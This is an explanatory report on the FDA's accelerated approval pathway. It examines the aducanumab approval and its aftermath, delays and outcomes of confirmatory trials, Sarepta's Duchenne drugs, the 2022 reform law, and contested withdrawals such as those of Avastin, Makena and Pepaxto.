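Biogen attributed the conflict to dosing. About two-thirds of the patients carried ApoE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's and of brain swelling on aducanumab. To protect carriers, Biogen at first limited them to 6 mg/kg in the high-dose groups, while non-carriers got 10 mg/kg. It raised the carriers' target to 10 mg/kg in March 2017, after further tests suggested that they could tolerate it if the dose increased gradually. By then ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE, so fewer of its patients got the full benefit of the change. In EMERGE, 29% of the high-dose group received all 14 possible doses of 10 mg/kg, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

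Biogen and FDA then looked only at patients who had enrolled in time to have a chance of getting all 14 doses. In this subset, the high dose slowed decline by a similar amount in both trials. Statistical models based on how much drug each patient had received were consistent with this result.

Tristan Massie, FDA's statistical reviewer, objected that an analysis devised after the results were known could not replace the planned comparison. Researchers can divide the patients in a failed trial in many ways, and one of those groups will often look good by chance. He also argued that the data did not fit the explanation that patients had received too little drug. In ENGAGE, the low dose had done better than the high dose, when that explanation predicted the opposite. Non-carriers had been assigned to 10 mg/kg from the start, yet they tended to benefit less than carriers.

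Massie offered another explanation for EMERGE's success. Among carriers, placebo patients who enrolled after the dose change declined much faster than those who enrolled before it, which could have made the drug look better than it was. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, replied that the high dose beat placebo by 0.35 points among patients who enrolled before the change and by 0.38 points among those who enrolled after it, so the later patients did not account for the result.

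Krudys's figures answer Massie's point, but they also weaken the dosing argument. If the higher dose was what made the drug work, the benefit should have grown after the change, and it barely did. (This is a rough test, because carriers who enrolled earlier could move up to the higher dose partway through.)

FDA's reviewers also found that nine patients in ENGAGE's high-dose group had declined unusually fast, compared with four or five in each of the other groups. Removing such patients changed the result from 2% more decline than placebo to 6% less, still far from the 22% reduction in EMERGE. FDA concluded only that lower exposure was "a small but contributing factor". The dosing theory was plausible, but testing it properly required a new trial.

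### The advisory committee

On November 6, 2020, FDA took the application to its outside advisers on neurological drugs. Massie told them there was "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug slowed the disease, as RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reported. The neuroscience office, led by Billy Dunn, presented a much more favorable view.

FDA asked the 11 voting members four questions:

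| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does the phase 1 study provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

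None of the 11 committee members recommended approval. According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, members repeatedly referred to Massie's review, and most saw no good reason to judge EMERGE separately from ENGAGE, the identically designed trial.

FDA did not ask the advisory committee whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which is the standard for accelerated approval. Dunn told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The members still discussed amyloid, and they mostly agreed that the drug removed plaques but doubted that this was related to how patients did.

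### The switch to accelerated approval

FDA spent nine months considering aducanumab for traditional approval. On March 31 and April 7, 2021, an internal council that advises on difficult decisions reviewed the application, and its experts gave unfavorable feedback. Officials did not seriously discuss accelerated approval until after the second meeting, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the staffs of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. On April 26, most of FDA's senior drug officials supported accelerated approval. The head of the biostatistics office dissented because she thought the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval. FDA told Biogen about the plan on April 28 and approved the drug on June 7.

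Neither the outside advisers nor the internal council had considered accelerated approval. FDA's 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's still stated that there was no "sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on measures such as amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

FDA had substantial arguments for changing its position. Amyloid plaques are part of the definition of Alzheimer's disease, and the inherited forms suggest that amyloid can cause it. Most earlier amyloid drugs had failed, but many had removed little or no plaque, and some trials had included patients without plaque. FDA's pharmacologists compared seven antibodies and found that those that removed more plaque tended to slow decline more. FDA also cited new results from two other experimental antibodies, Eli Lilly's donanemab and Eisai and Biogen's lecanemab, as the trade publication Pink Sheet reported in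 *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. Patients and their families had told the agency they wanted a drug that was likely to work, even if some doubt remained.

The weakest part of the case was aducanumab's own data. Dunn's office plotted each group's reduction in amyloid against its clinical benefit and found a strong relationship in every group "except, as expected, for the high dose arm" of ENGAGE. Across the four phase 3 groups in the first table, the R² between amyloid reduction and clinical benefit is 0.06 with that group and 0.92 without it. Four points are too few for either number to mean much, and FDA also had the phase 1 groups, which fit the pattern. But the group FDA treated as an exception was one of only two that tested the high dose in phase 3.

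Among individual patients in EMERGE, the correlation between amyloid reduction and slower decline was only 0.19. Massie considered this evidence against the surrogate. FDA's pharmacologists replied that comparisons between individuals can mislead because randomization balances groups, not the individuals within them. They were right that patient-level correlations cannot settle whether the surrogate is valid, but the case for it then rested mostly on the group-level comparison, with its awkward exception.

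Dunn's office anticipated the complaint that it was using a surrogate to rescue a failed drug. In its memorandum, FDA acknowledged that companies often ask for approval based on a surrogate after a trial fails, and that this is typically inappropriate. The agency argued that aducanumab was different because EMERGE had provided real evidence of a benefit. That distinction is reasonable only if EMERGE's result was right and ENGAGE's was wrong, and FDA had turned to accelerated approval because it could not establish that. Using the surrogate also saved no time, since the trials had measured both amyloid and clinical decline over the same 78 weeks.

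### Swelling, bleeding and the first label

Aducanumab's main danger is a set of changes on brain scans, including swelling and small bleeds, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). In the two phase 3 trials, 41% of patients on 10 mg/kg had ARIA, compared with 10% on placebo. Swelling occurred in 35% of patients on that dose and 3% on placebo, and was about twice as common in carriers of ApoE ε4 as in non-carriers. Small bleeds in the brain tissue occurred in 19% and 7%, respectively.

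About 24% of patients with ARIA had symptoms, most often headache and sometimes confusion or dizziness, and the swelling nearly always went away. FDA's safety reviewers attributed no deaths to the drug. But the trials had scanned patients often and had excluded people with bleeding disorders and most people on blood thinners. The label called for a recent scan before treatment and only two scans during the first year, so doctors could have been treating frailer patients with less monitoring than the trials had.

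The first label covered any stage of Alzheimer's, though Biogen had tested aducanumab only in the early stages. FDA itself had suggested the broad wording, reasoning that the drug would bind to amyloid at any stage and that patients who started early should not lose access as they got worse. Biogen staff worried about the lack of evidence, but company documents recorded "NO plan to push back". After a month of criticism, Biogen asked FDA to add to the label that treatment should begin in patients with mild disease.

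### Price, Medicare and the end of the drug

Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year for a patient of average weight. It had estimated that sales could peak at $18 billion a year, or about 320,000 patients at that price. Within weeks, three members of the advisory committee resigned. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Several large hospitals declined to give the drug, and Biogen halved the price starting in January 2022. Its 2021 revenue from Aduhelm was $3 million, equivalent to a year's treatment for about 54 patients at the original price.

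Biogen expected Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to cover more than 85% of aducanumab patients. FDA approval allows a company to sell a drug but does not oblige Medicare to pay for every use. In April 2022, Medicare decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in approved or government-supported studies. A month later, Biogen announced it was dismantling most of its sales operation for the drug.

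FDA required a confirmatory trial but gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete it and until February 2030 to report the results. Aducanumab could therefore have been on the market for more than eight years before anyone knew whether it worked. Biogen enrolled about 1,000 patients at more than 200 sites in the trial, called ENVISION. In January 2024, it announced that it would end the trial that May and give up its license for the drug in November, according to the coverage listed with Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* Biogen said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and had not found a new problem with safety or effectiveness, but the trial never provided the evidence FDA had required.

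### What the House investigation found

Staff of the House committees investigated the approval for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. They traced FDA's unusual role to May 2019, when Dunn discussed the halted trials with Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, at a conference. The next month, FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the data together.

Between July 2019 and July 2020, FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including more than 40 meetings of a joint working group. The House committees found no official record of at least 66 of the calls and exchanges. FDA's statisticians took part at first but were no longer invited after they raised concerns around October 2019.

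FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The agency had used that format only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. FDA staff once asked Biogen to move an agency-written paragraph into the company's part of the document. The agency and the company had worked together on both the company's argument and the response to it, so advisers who thought the response was independent were mistaken.

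The advocacy group Public Citizen had already complained about this relationship in its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen's BLA for Aducanumab* (2020), which led FDA to review its own conduct. The internal review defended the frequent contact as appropriate for a disease with such poor treatments, especially since Dunn had thought that EMERGE might be "a home run", but it concluded that the joint document was a mistake because FDA's reviewers disagreed so strongly. The House staff did not accept the defense of the frequent contact, because FDA had agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analyses needed to make sense of the conflicting trials.

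The investigators also obtained Biogen's commercial plans. In a September 2020 presentation to its board, the company stated, "Our ambition is to make history". In some plans, it expected to spend more than $3.3 billion on sales and marketing between 2020 and 2024, over two and a half times what it had spent developing the drug. In another presentation, it estimated that aducanumab could cost Medicare $12 billion in one year. These documents show why Biogen wanted approval so badly, but they are not evidence that FDA staff cared about the company's revenue. The agency's enthusiasm is easier to explain by the fact that no existing drug slowed the disease.

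### Whether later drugs vindicated the decision

Lecanemab and donanemab, which also remove amyloid plaques, have since succeeded in large phase 3 trials. Eisai and Biogen tested lecanemab in 1,795 patients with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, patients on the drug declined 0.45 points less on the same 18-point scale than those on placebo, or 27% less. For donanemab, the difference was 0.70 points, or 29%. FDA converted lecanemab's accelerated approval to a traditional one in July 2023 and gave donanemab traditional approval a year later. FDA saw the lecanemab results as vindicating its approach to Alzheimer's drugs, according to coverage listed with Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review*.

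FDA has a good case for the surrogate. In 2021, it predicted that antibodies that removed enough plaque would slow decline, and two of them did. But Roche's antibody gantenerumab failed in two phase 3 trials in 2022. Roche reported that the drug had removed less amyloid than expected, so a modest reduction may not be enough to help patients. ENGAGE is harder to reconcile with the surrogate, because its high-dose group lost more amyloid than either low-dose group and still did no better than placebo. A large reduction in amyloid now seems to make a small benefit likely in early disease, but not certain.

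The later trials provide less support for the approval of aducanumab itself. They make it more likely that EMERGE's positive result was correct, because a drug that removes plaque now seems more likely to work than it did in 2020. But the confidence interval for the high dose in ENGAGE excluded a benefit greater than 0.26 points, a little over half of what lecanemab achieved. Aducanumab also caused brain swelling nearly three times as often as lecanemab, which caused it in about 13% of patients. A regulator could therefore accept amyloid as a surrogate and still reject aducanumab.

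FDA also could not have known in 2021 how the later trials would turn out. It had promising phase 2 results for both drugs by then, but some of them came after the advisory committee met, and FDA did not reconvene the committee to consider them. The lecanemab trial was already underway and reported its main result in September 2022, less than 16 months after FDA approved aducanumab. If FDA had waited for that result, few patients would have missed out on aducanumab, because hardly anyone was taking it. But use was that low only because hospitals and insurers had refused to rely on FDA's decision.

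## Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval

Biogen ended aducanumab's confirmatory trial before it produced a result. Most companies eventually report results from theirs, but often later than they agreed. Even results that satisfy FDA do not always show that patients live longer or feel better.

When FDA grants accelerated approval, it agrees with the company on dates for completing the confirmatory trial and submitting the final report, and lists them in the approval letter. If the trial is under way but behind schedule, FDA may agree to later dates. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022), the agency reports each trial's status on its website but doesn't routinely post the new dates. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how far a trial is behind its original schedule.

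### Why a trial gets harder once the drug is on sale

Patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without one, as health officials had feared with ddI. Someone with a fatal disease is unlikely to risk getting a placebo instead of a drug that FDA has approved. Patients already enrolled may leave for the same reason, as volunteers in the COVID-19 vaccine trials could once they became eligible for a vaccine.

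Cancer trials also need to be larger if control patients switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, because switching hides part of the drug's effect on survival. Suppose half of the control patients would die within two years and the drug would lower that to 40%. A trial needs about 515 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the control patients switch and get the drug's full benefit, deaths in the control group fall to 45%. The difference is then 5 points instead of 10, and detecting it takes about 2,050 patients in each group.

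Changes in standard care can also delay a confirmatory trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe the case of pralatrexate (Folotyn), a drug for a rare lymphoma. FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2009, when no confirmatory trial was underway. Doctors then began using it as part of standard care, which made enrollment harder each year. The company also failed to settle on a dose for combining it with other drugs, and in 2019 another company acquired the product. FDA and the new owner have agreed on a trial that should finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

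Approval also weakens a company's incentive to finish a trial quickly, because the company is already earning revenue from the drug and a failed trial could end it. Insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they suspected some companies of delaying bad news, while drugmakers replied that the vast majority act in good faith. The health department's inspector general estimated that between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates.

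Companies tend to take longer to confirm weaker drugs. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 cancer uses that FDA had converted to traditional approval. Conversion took a median of 3.8 years if the original trial had shown only a low benefit, compared with 2.4 years for the rest. Companies may have stalled on drugs they had doubts about, but a small benefit also takes a larger or longer trial to detect, so the delay does not show what they intended.

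### How many trials finish, and how late

Beakes-Read and colleagues, who worked for the drugmaker Amgen, analyzed the 278 accelerated approvals granted from December 1992 to December 2021. FDA had converted 139 of them to regular approval, after a median of 3.2 years. Another 32 had been withdrawn, and 107 were still waiting for a trial to finish or for FDA to review it.

| Year of accelerated approval | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending | Median years to conversion |
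|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 2.3 |

The overall conversion rate of 50% is low mainly because many of the approvals were recent. Of the 111 approvals in the first two decades, FDA converted 88 (79%), 18 were withdrawn, and five were still unresolved at least ten years later.

The 2.3-year median for the last decade includes only drugs that had already converted, so it may exaggerate how much faster conversion has become. Suppose ten drugs approved on the same day take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 years to convert. Their median is 5.5 years, but an analysis done after five years would include only the five fastest, whose median is 3. Beakes-Read and colleagues note that their figure will change as more trials finish.

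The same problem may affect a more recent comparison for cancer drugs, in which the average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If the researchers grouped drugs by the date of their accelerated approval, the second figure omits the slowest recent ones. Among cancer uses approved between 2013 and 2017, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, according to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research. Missing slow drugs cannot explain this rise, because they would make later approvals look faster. The rise is based on only a few dozen drugs, but it leaves doubt about whether companies are confirming cancer drugs any sooner than they were a decade ago.

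Estimates of how many trials are late differ widely. In 2022, the inspector general reported that the original completion date had passed for 35 of 104 drugs with incomplete trials. The Amgen analysis, published the same year, found only three approvals that had missed their deadlines, which FDA informally calls "delinquent." It also found five "dangling" approvals, whose drugs remained on the market although their trials had not confirmed a benefit.

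Much of the gap comes from how "late" is defined. Amgen's staff looked closely only at the 30 pending drugs that had been on the market for more than 3.2 years, and counted a trial as on time if it was meeting its revised dates. Of the 22 they called on time, 12 had revised dates. Some dates were revised for good reasons. Three companies had lost time to the pandemic, and in four cancer trials the patients' disease was progressing more slowly than expected, so researchers had to wait longer for enough data. Revised dates are a fair way to judge whether a company is cooperating with FDA, but the inspector general's count is a better measure of whether patients are taking an unconfirmed drug for longer than FDA had planned, for whatever reason.

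### Conversion is not proof that patients live longer

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined what confirmatory trials had found for 46 cancer uses that FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. AACR reported that ten had been withdrawn and seven still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years, which leaves 29 that FDA had converted to regular approval.

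But only 20 of the 46 had been shown to extend survival or improve quality of life. Another 19 had not, and seven had no results yet, according to the study's published summary. So at least 9 of the 29 conversions must have gone to drugs that had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life. In a separate count of 48 conversions, 29 of those rested on surrogates. The researchers relied on published survival and quality-of-life data, which could have made the drugs look better than they were, as OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* noted.

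Later studies show a similar gap. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 cancer uses approved between 2012 and 2020. The FDA considered the benefit verified for 51, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival. Another 30 had no such evidence, and the effect on survival was unknown for the remaining 33. Tibau and colleagues found a survival benefit for 34 of their 102 converted uses.

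The other drugs may still help patients. Their trials may have missed a survival benefit because control patients switched treatments or because the trials were too small. A drug that holds back a tumor can also spare a patient pain or another round of chemotherapy. Patients who benefit in this way should report feeling better, but only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. The results were more favorable on a European rating scale that also accounts for side effects and delayed progression, with 46 of 98 trials showing a high benefit and 23 a low one.

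Drugs that extended survival also tended to convert to regular approval sooner, after a median of 2.2 years, against 3.7 years for the others. Tibau and colleagues conclude that patients and doctors should treat a long delay as a warning. Delay is only a rough guide, because trials run late for many reasons, but a patient can check how long a drug has been waiting without understanding its biology.

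### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy gradually destroys the muscles of boys who cannot make enough dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibers. The dystrophin gene consists of segments called exons, and in many patients a missing exon prevents cells from reading the rest correctly. Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen (Exondys 51) to make cells skip exon 51, which lets some patients produce a shortened but partly working protein.

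Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, offered a comparison for judging how much dystrophin a boy would need. People with Becker make a shortened form of the protein at about 10 to 50% of the normal level. Some research suggested that patients would need at least 15%, and key FDA staff thought that 10% would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. FDA missed its target date for a decision in May 2016 and asked Sarepta for dystrophin measurements from 13 more patients, taken before treatment and after 48 weeks, according to BioCentury's *Eteplirsen regulatory update* (2016). Dystrophin in the trials was less than 1% of normal, and patients had not improved on the clinical endpoint, the distance they could walk in six minutes. FDA approved the drug later that year despite sharp disagreement among its staff.

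Sarepta was supposed to finish the confirmatory trial in 2020 and submit its report in 2021. In June 2019, it sent FDA a plan to begin enrollment late that year and have results in 2024, according to STAT's *As Sarepta awaits approval of new Duchenne drug* (2019). An FDA spokesperson said the company still had to meet the original dates. It missed them, and in April 2026 Kaltenboeck and colleagues reported that Sarepta was still selling the drug, which can cost up to $1 million a year for a heavier patient, without having produced the confirmatory data.

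Even a trial completed on time might not have shown whether the drug works. BioPharma Dive (2025) pointed out that FDA required only a study of whether higher doses work better, not whether the drug slows the disease. If boys on a higher dose did better, that would be good evidence that the drug does something. But if all the groups did equally well, we still wouldn't know whether the drug works at every dose or at none.

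FDA later approved two related drugs, golodirsen (Vyondys 53) in 2019 and casimersen (Amondys 45) in 2021, because they raised dystrophin, according to NeurologyLive (2026). They skip different exons and so treat different patients. For these drugs, Sarepta did run a placebo-controlled trial with a clinical endpoint. The trial, ESSENCE, took nine years and included 225 boys aged 6 to 13. Its main measure was how fast the boys could climb four steps after 96 weeks.

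Sarepta (2025) announced in November that boys on the drugs had done better than those on placebo by 0.05 steps per second, with a p-value of 0.309. That implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 steps per second worse to 0.15 better. The trial therefore failed to show that the drugs work, though it did not rule out a modest benefit.

Sarepta blamed the pandemic. The patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD, 2025) reported that 43% of the patients whose time in the trial overlapped with the pandemic missed consecutive doses. Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, said boys stuck at home had also lost fitness. When the company removed those 57 patients, the difference among the remaining 168 rose to 0.11 steps per second (p = 0.09).

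This is a more reasonable way to divide the patients than many, because the pandemic affected boys on the drugs and on placebo alike. But the result was still not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The numbers also fit the explanation poorly. If the difference was 0.11 in 168 patients and 0.05 in all 225, it must have been about −0.1 in the other 57, so boys on the drugs did worse than those on placebo. Missed doses could erase a benefit but not cause harm. With only 57 patients, the reversal was probably due to chance, which could just as easily have improved the result in the other 168.

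The company also cites studies of patients treated outside trials, including one that associated golodirsen with a 7.5-year delay in needing a ventilator at night. These studies were not randomized, so patients who got the drug may also have had better care. Sarepta's strongest argument for keeping the drugs on the market is probably their safety, since side effects in ESSENCE were mostly mild and about as common on placebo.

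Ingram told analysts he did not expect FDA to withdraw the drugs. He said that when FDA approved golodirsen, it told the company it would seek withdrawal only "in a scenario where no relevant analysis would confirm a clinical benefit". If his account is right, almost any company could meet FDA's standard by trying enough analyses. FDA had already converted the approval of Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, after its trial missed its main goal. Sarepta's four products brought in close to $2 billion in 2024, according to BioPharma Dive.

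FDA has not yet decided what to do about golodirsen and casimersen. BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* reported that the agency had agreed to consider more data from the failed trial. By June 30, 2026, FDA had accepted Sarepta's applications to convert both accelerated approvals to traditional ones, which means only that the applications are complete enough to review. FDA aims to decide by February 28, 2027, and both drugs remain on sale during the review, according to PPMD's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval for AMONDYS 45* (2026). Golodirsen will have been on the market for more than seven years by that date.

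### What the 2022 reform law requires

After the aducanumab approval, Congress tightened the rules in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 (FDORA). The law lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval or within a set time afterward. FDA can also specify how the company must run the trial, including enrollment targets and a completion date. The company must report its progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. If the company does not pursue the trial diligently, FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure that the law created.

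The law does not define "underway". In its draft guidance of January 2025, FDA proposed three conditions that a trial would generally have to meet:

- its target completion date is realistic for a company that works diligently;
- the company's progress and plans give FDA enough reason to expect that it will finish on time;
- it has begun enrolling patients.

FDA wants patients enrolled in the part of the trial that will measure the benefit, so enrolling a few people in a preliminary phase to test doses would not count as having the trial underway. To judge progress, FDA plans to look at how many hospitals are taking part and how quickly patients are joining, and it expects the company to propose benchmarks in advance. A company that misses a benchmark can still get approval if FDA accepts its explanation. If FDA requires a trial to be underway, it says it will withhold approval until the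 trial is. The guidance is not binding, and FDA had not published a final version by May 2026 (Anbil, 2026, *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*).

There is good evidence that starting confirmatory trials early brings earlier answers. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was underway at accelerated approval and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Some of that difference arises because a trial that starts two years sooner will tend to finish two years sooner. Companies may also be quicker to start trials of drugs they believe in. But a gap of almost three years is consistent with reports from companies and FDA that enrollment is harder after approval, and drugmakers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they largely welcomed the new rule for that reason.

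The rule may change less in cancer than elsewhere. FDA had already said in 2014 that it expected companies either to have a trial underway at approval or to have agreed on its final design. In the 102 cases Tibau and colleagues studied, 81 trials had already begun. Starting a trial early also does not guarantee a useful result. The ESSENCE trial was already running when FDA approved golodirsen and casimersen, but it did not produce a result until 2025, and that result was ambiguous.

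### The rare-disease objection

Companies and patient advocates argue that requiring every confirmatory trial to start before accelerated approval would discourage work on rare diseases. Pink Sheet's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn't Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval* reported that FDA may not have accepted any surrogate endpoint for such a disease, so a company would have to pay for a confirmatory trial before knowing whether its early results could win approval. A large drugmaker can absorb that risk, but many rare-disease drugs come from small companies with no other products.

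Stealth BioTherapeutics was in this position with elamipretide (Forzinity), a drug for Barth syndrome, which weakens the heart and slows growth in boys. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have the disease. FDA refused to review Stealth's 2021 application because the drug had not beaten placebo in the randomized part of its trial. The agency later turned down a second application but suggested that the company seek accelerated approval based on the strength of patients' knee muscles. Stealth laid off 30% of its staff after the rejection, then applied for accelerated approval and received it in September 2025.

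Stealth had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a priority review voucher, a transferable right to a faster FDA review that it would receive only on approval. If FDA had required the trial before approval, the company would not yet have had that money. FDA instead told the company to begin enrolling patients in early 2026.

Under the draft guidance, FDA may waive the requirement for very small groups of patients with great need if the company justifies the waiver, or when a trial has to wait for an event such as an outbreak. The guidance also notes that researchers know the usual course of some rare diseases well enough to confirm a benefit without randomly assigning patients, in which case selling the drug interferes less with the study.

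The objection is strongest when it concerns money. A shortage of patients can be a reason to start the trial early. If a disease affects 150 people and most of them start taking the drug after approval, there may be nobody left for a control group, and a trial that hasn't begun by then may never happen. One way to address both problems is to run a single randomized trial, with the regulator approving the drug on early surrogate endpoint results and the trial continuing until the clinical results arrive. The company then pays for one trial instead of two and enrolls its patients before the drug goes on sale, though it still has to raise the money in advance.

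### An approval from November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the FDA gave accelerated approval to an injected form of amivantamab (Rybrevant Faspro) for advanced head and neck cancer that has progressed despite platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy. Tumors shrank substantially or disappeared in 42% of 102 patients (95% confidence interval, 32 to 52%), according to OncLive's *November Roundup of FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026). The response lasted more than six months in 56% of the patients who responded, or about 24 people.

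A phase 3 confirmatory trial is already underway, as FDA now prefers. It tests amivantamab with chemotherapy and the immunotherapy pembrolizumab in patients receiving their first treatment for advanced disease. The new approval does not cover these patients, so they cannot get the drug under it instead of joining the trial. FDA recognizes this advantage of testing a drug at an earlier stage of disease in its draft guidance.

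The drawback is that the trial will test a somewhat different use of the drug. If the combination helps newly treated patients live longer, amivantamab will clearly be an active drug, but doctors will still have to infer how much it helps when given alone to people who have run out of other treatments. If the trial fails, the drug might still work in those people. Testing it in them would give a clearer answer, but those patients can now get it by prescription.

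## Withdrawing a drug when the benefit is not confirmed

When a confirmatory trial fails, FDA usually asks the company to give up the approval, and the company usually agrees. Gilead, for example, withdrew sacituzumab (Trodelvy) for urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder, after the drug failed to extend survival. Companies have formally contested a withdrawal only three times, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

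By one count, six cancer uses were withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 have been withdrawn since then. Withdrawals rose partly because FDA granted most of its accelerated approvals after 2011, so there were more that could fail. The agency had also begun pressing companies harder before Congress strengthened its powers in 2022. Withdrawals have continued this year, with selinexor (Xpovio) for a type of lymphoma in April and tazemetostat (Tazverik) for two cancers in June, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026).

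### What happens when a company refuses

The U.S. Code lets FDA withdraw an accelerated approval through an expedited procedure on any of four grounds:

- the company does not pursue the confirmatory trial diligently;
- the trial fails to verify the expected benefit;
- other evidence demonstrates that the drug "is not shown to be safe or effective";
- the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

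The law says that FDA "may" withdraw the drug in these cases, so the agency can also choose to leave it on sale.

Before the 2022 reform, a company could demand a public hearing. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the process. FDA's drug center sent the company a notice, and the company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence. At the hearing, an advisory committee questioned both sides and voted. FDA's leadership then made the decision.

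The 2022 law replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting, both with the commissioner or a deputy who had no part in the proposal. FDA must also invite public comments and respond to them. If the company asks, the agency must consult an advisory committee, unless one has already considered the matter. But the law set no deadlines for these steps, as AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* pointed out.

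In its 2024 draft guidance, FDA proposed giving companies about 30 days to appeal. It also plans to consult the advisory committee before it proposes a withdrawal, and a company that holds back evidence from that meeting may be unable to use it later. These changes should make the formal procedure faster, partly because the committee consultation, one of the slowest steps, will happen before the procedure begins.

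### The three contested cases

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | FDA proposes withdrawal | FDA orders withdrawal | Months from proposal to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab (Avastin), breast cancer | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 |
| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 |

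The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed progression, although it had not been shown to extend survival. After reviewing further trials, the agency's drug center concluded that the results did not justify keeping the approval. The advisory committee voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer use, and voted 6 to 0 for removal after a two-day hearing in June 2011, The ASCO Post reported. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, ordered the withdrawal that November (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). Bevacizumab stayed on the market for other cancers.

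Its maker, Genentech, had argued that the approval should stand while it was uncertain whether the drug helped. A trial can almost never rule out a small benefit, so on that view FDA could hardly ever withdraw an approval. Hamburg answered that FDA had approved the drug on the condition that later studies would verify its benefit. When they don't, she said, the approval should end except in unusual circumstances, a rule FDA still applies.

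Makena is a weekly hormone injection for women who are pregnant with one baby and have already had a spontaneous preterm birth. In the original trial, it reduced preterm births by 34%, according to PolicyLab, a research center at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. FDA considered this reasonably likely to mean healthier newborns and approved the drug on that basis. The confirmatory trial, which was nearly four times as large, found no significant effect on either newborns' health or preterm births.

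Covis, the company that had acquired Makena, argued that the second trial had mostly enrolled lower-risk women outside the United States. It pointed to an apparent benefit in 87 higher-risk women and proposed selling the drug only to women like them while it ran another trial. But Covis had picked this group after seeing the results. FDA's reviewers found no benefit in any of the groups the researchers had specified in advance. They also found no sign in the first trial that the drug worked better in women with the risk factors Covis cited.

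The advisory committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another study. Several members added that nobody had proved the drug useless. One of them, the statistician Susan Ellenberg, said they were "basically back to square zero".

Most of the 30 months went by before the hearing began. The company asked for a hearing nine days after FDA proposed the withdrawal, but FDA took until August 2021 to grant it. Another 14 months passed while the two sides prepared and argued over documents. FDA ordered the withdrawal within six months of the hearing.

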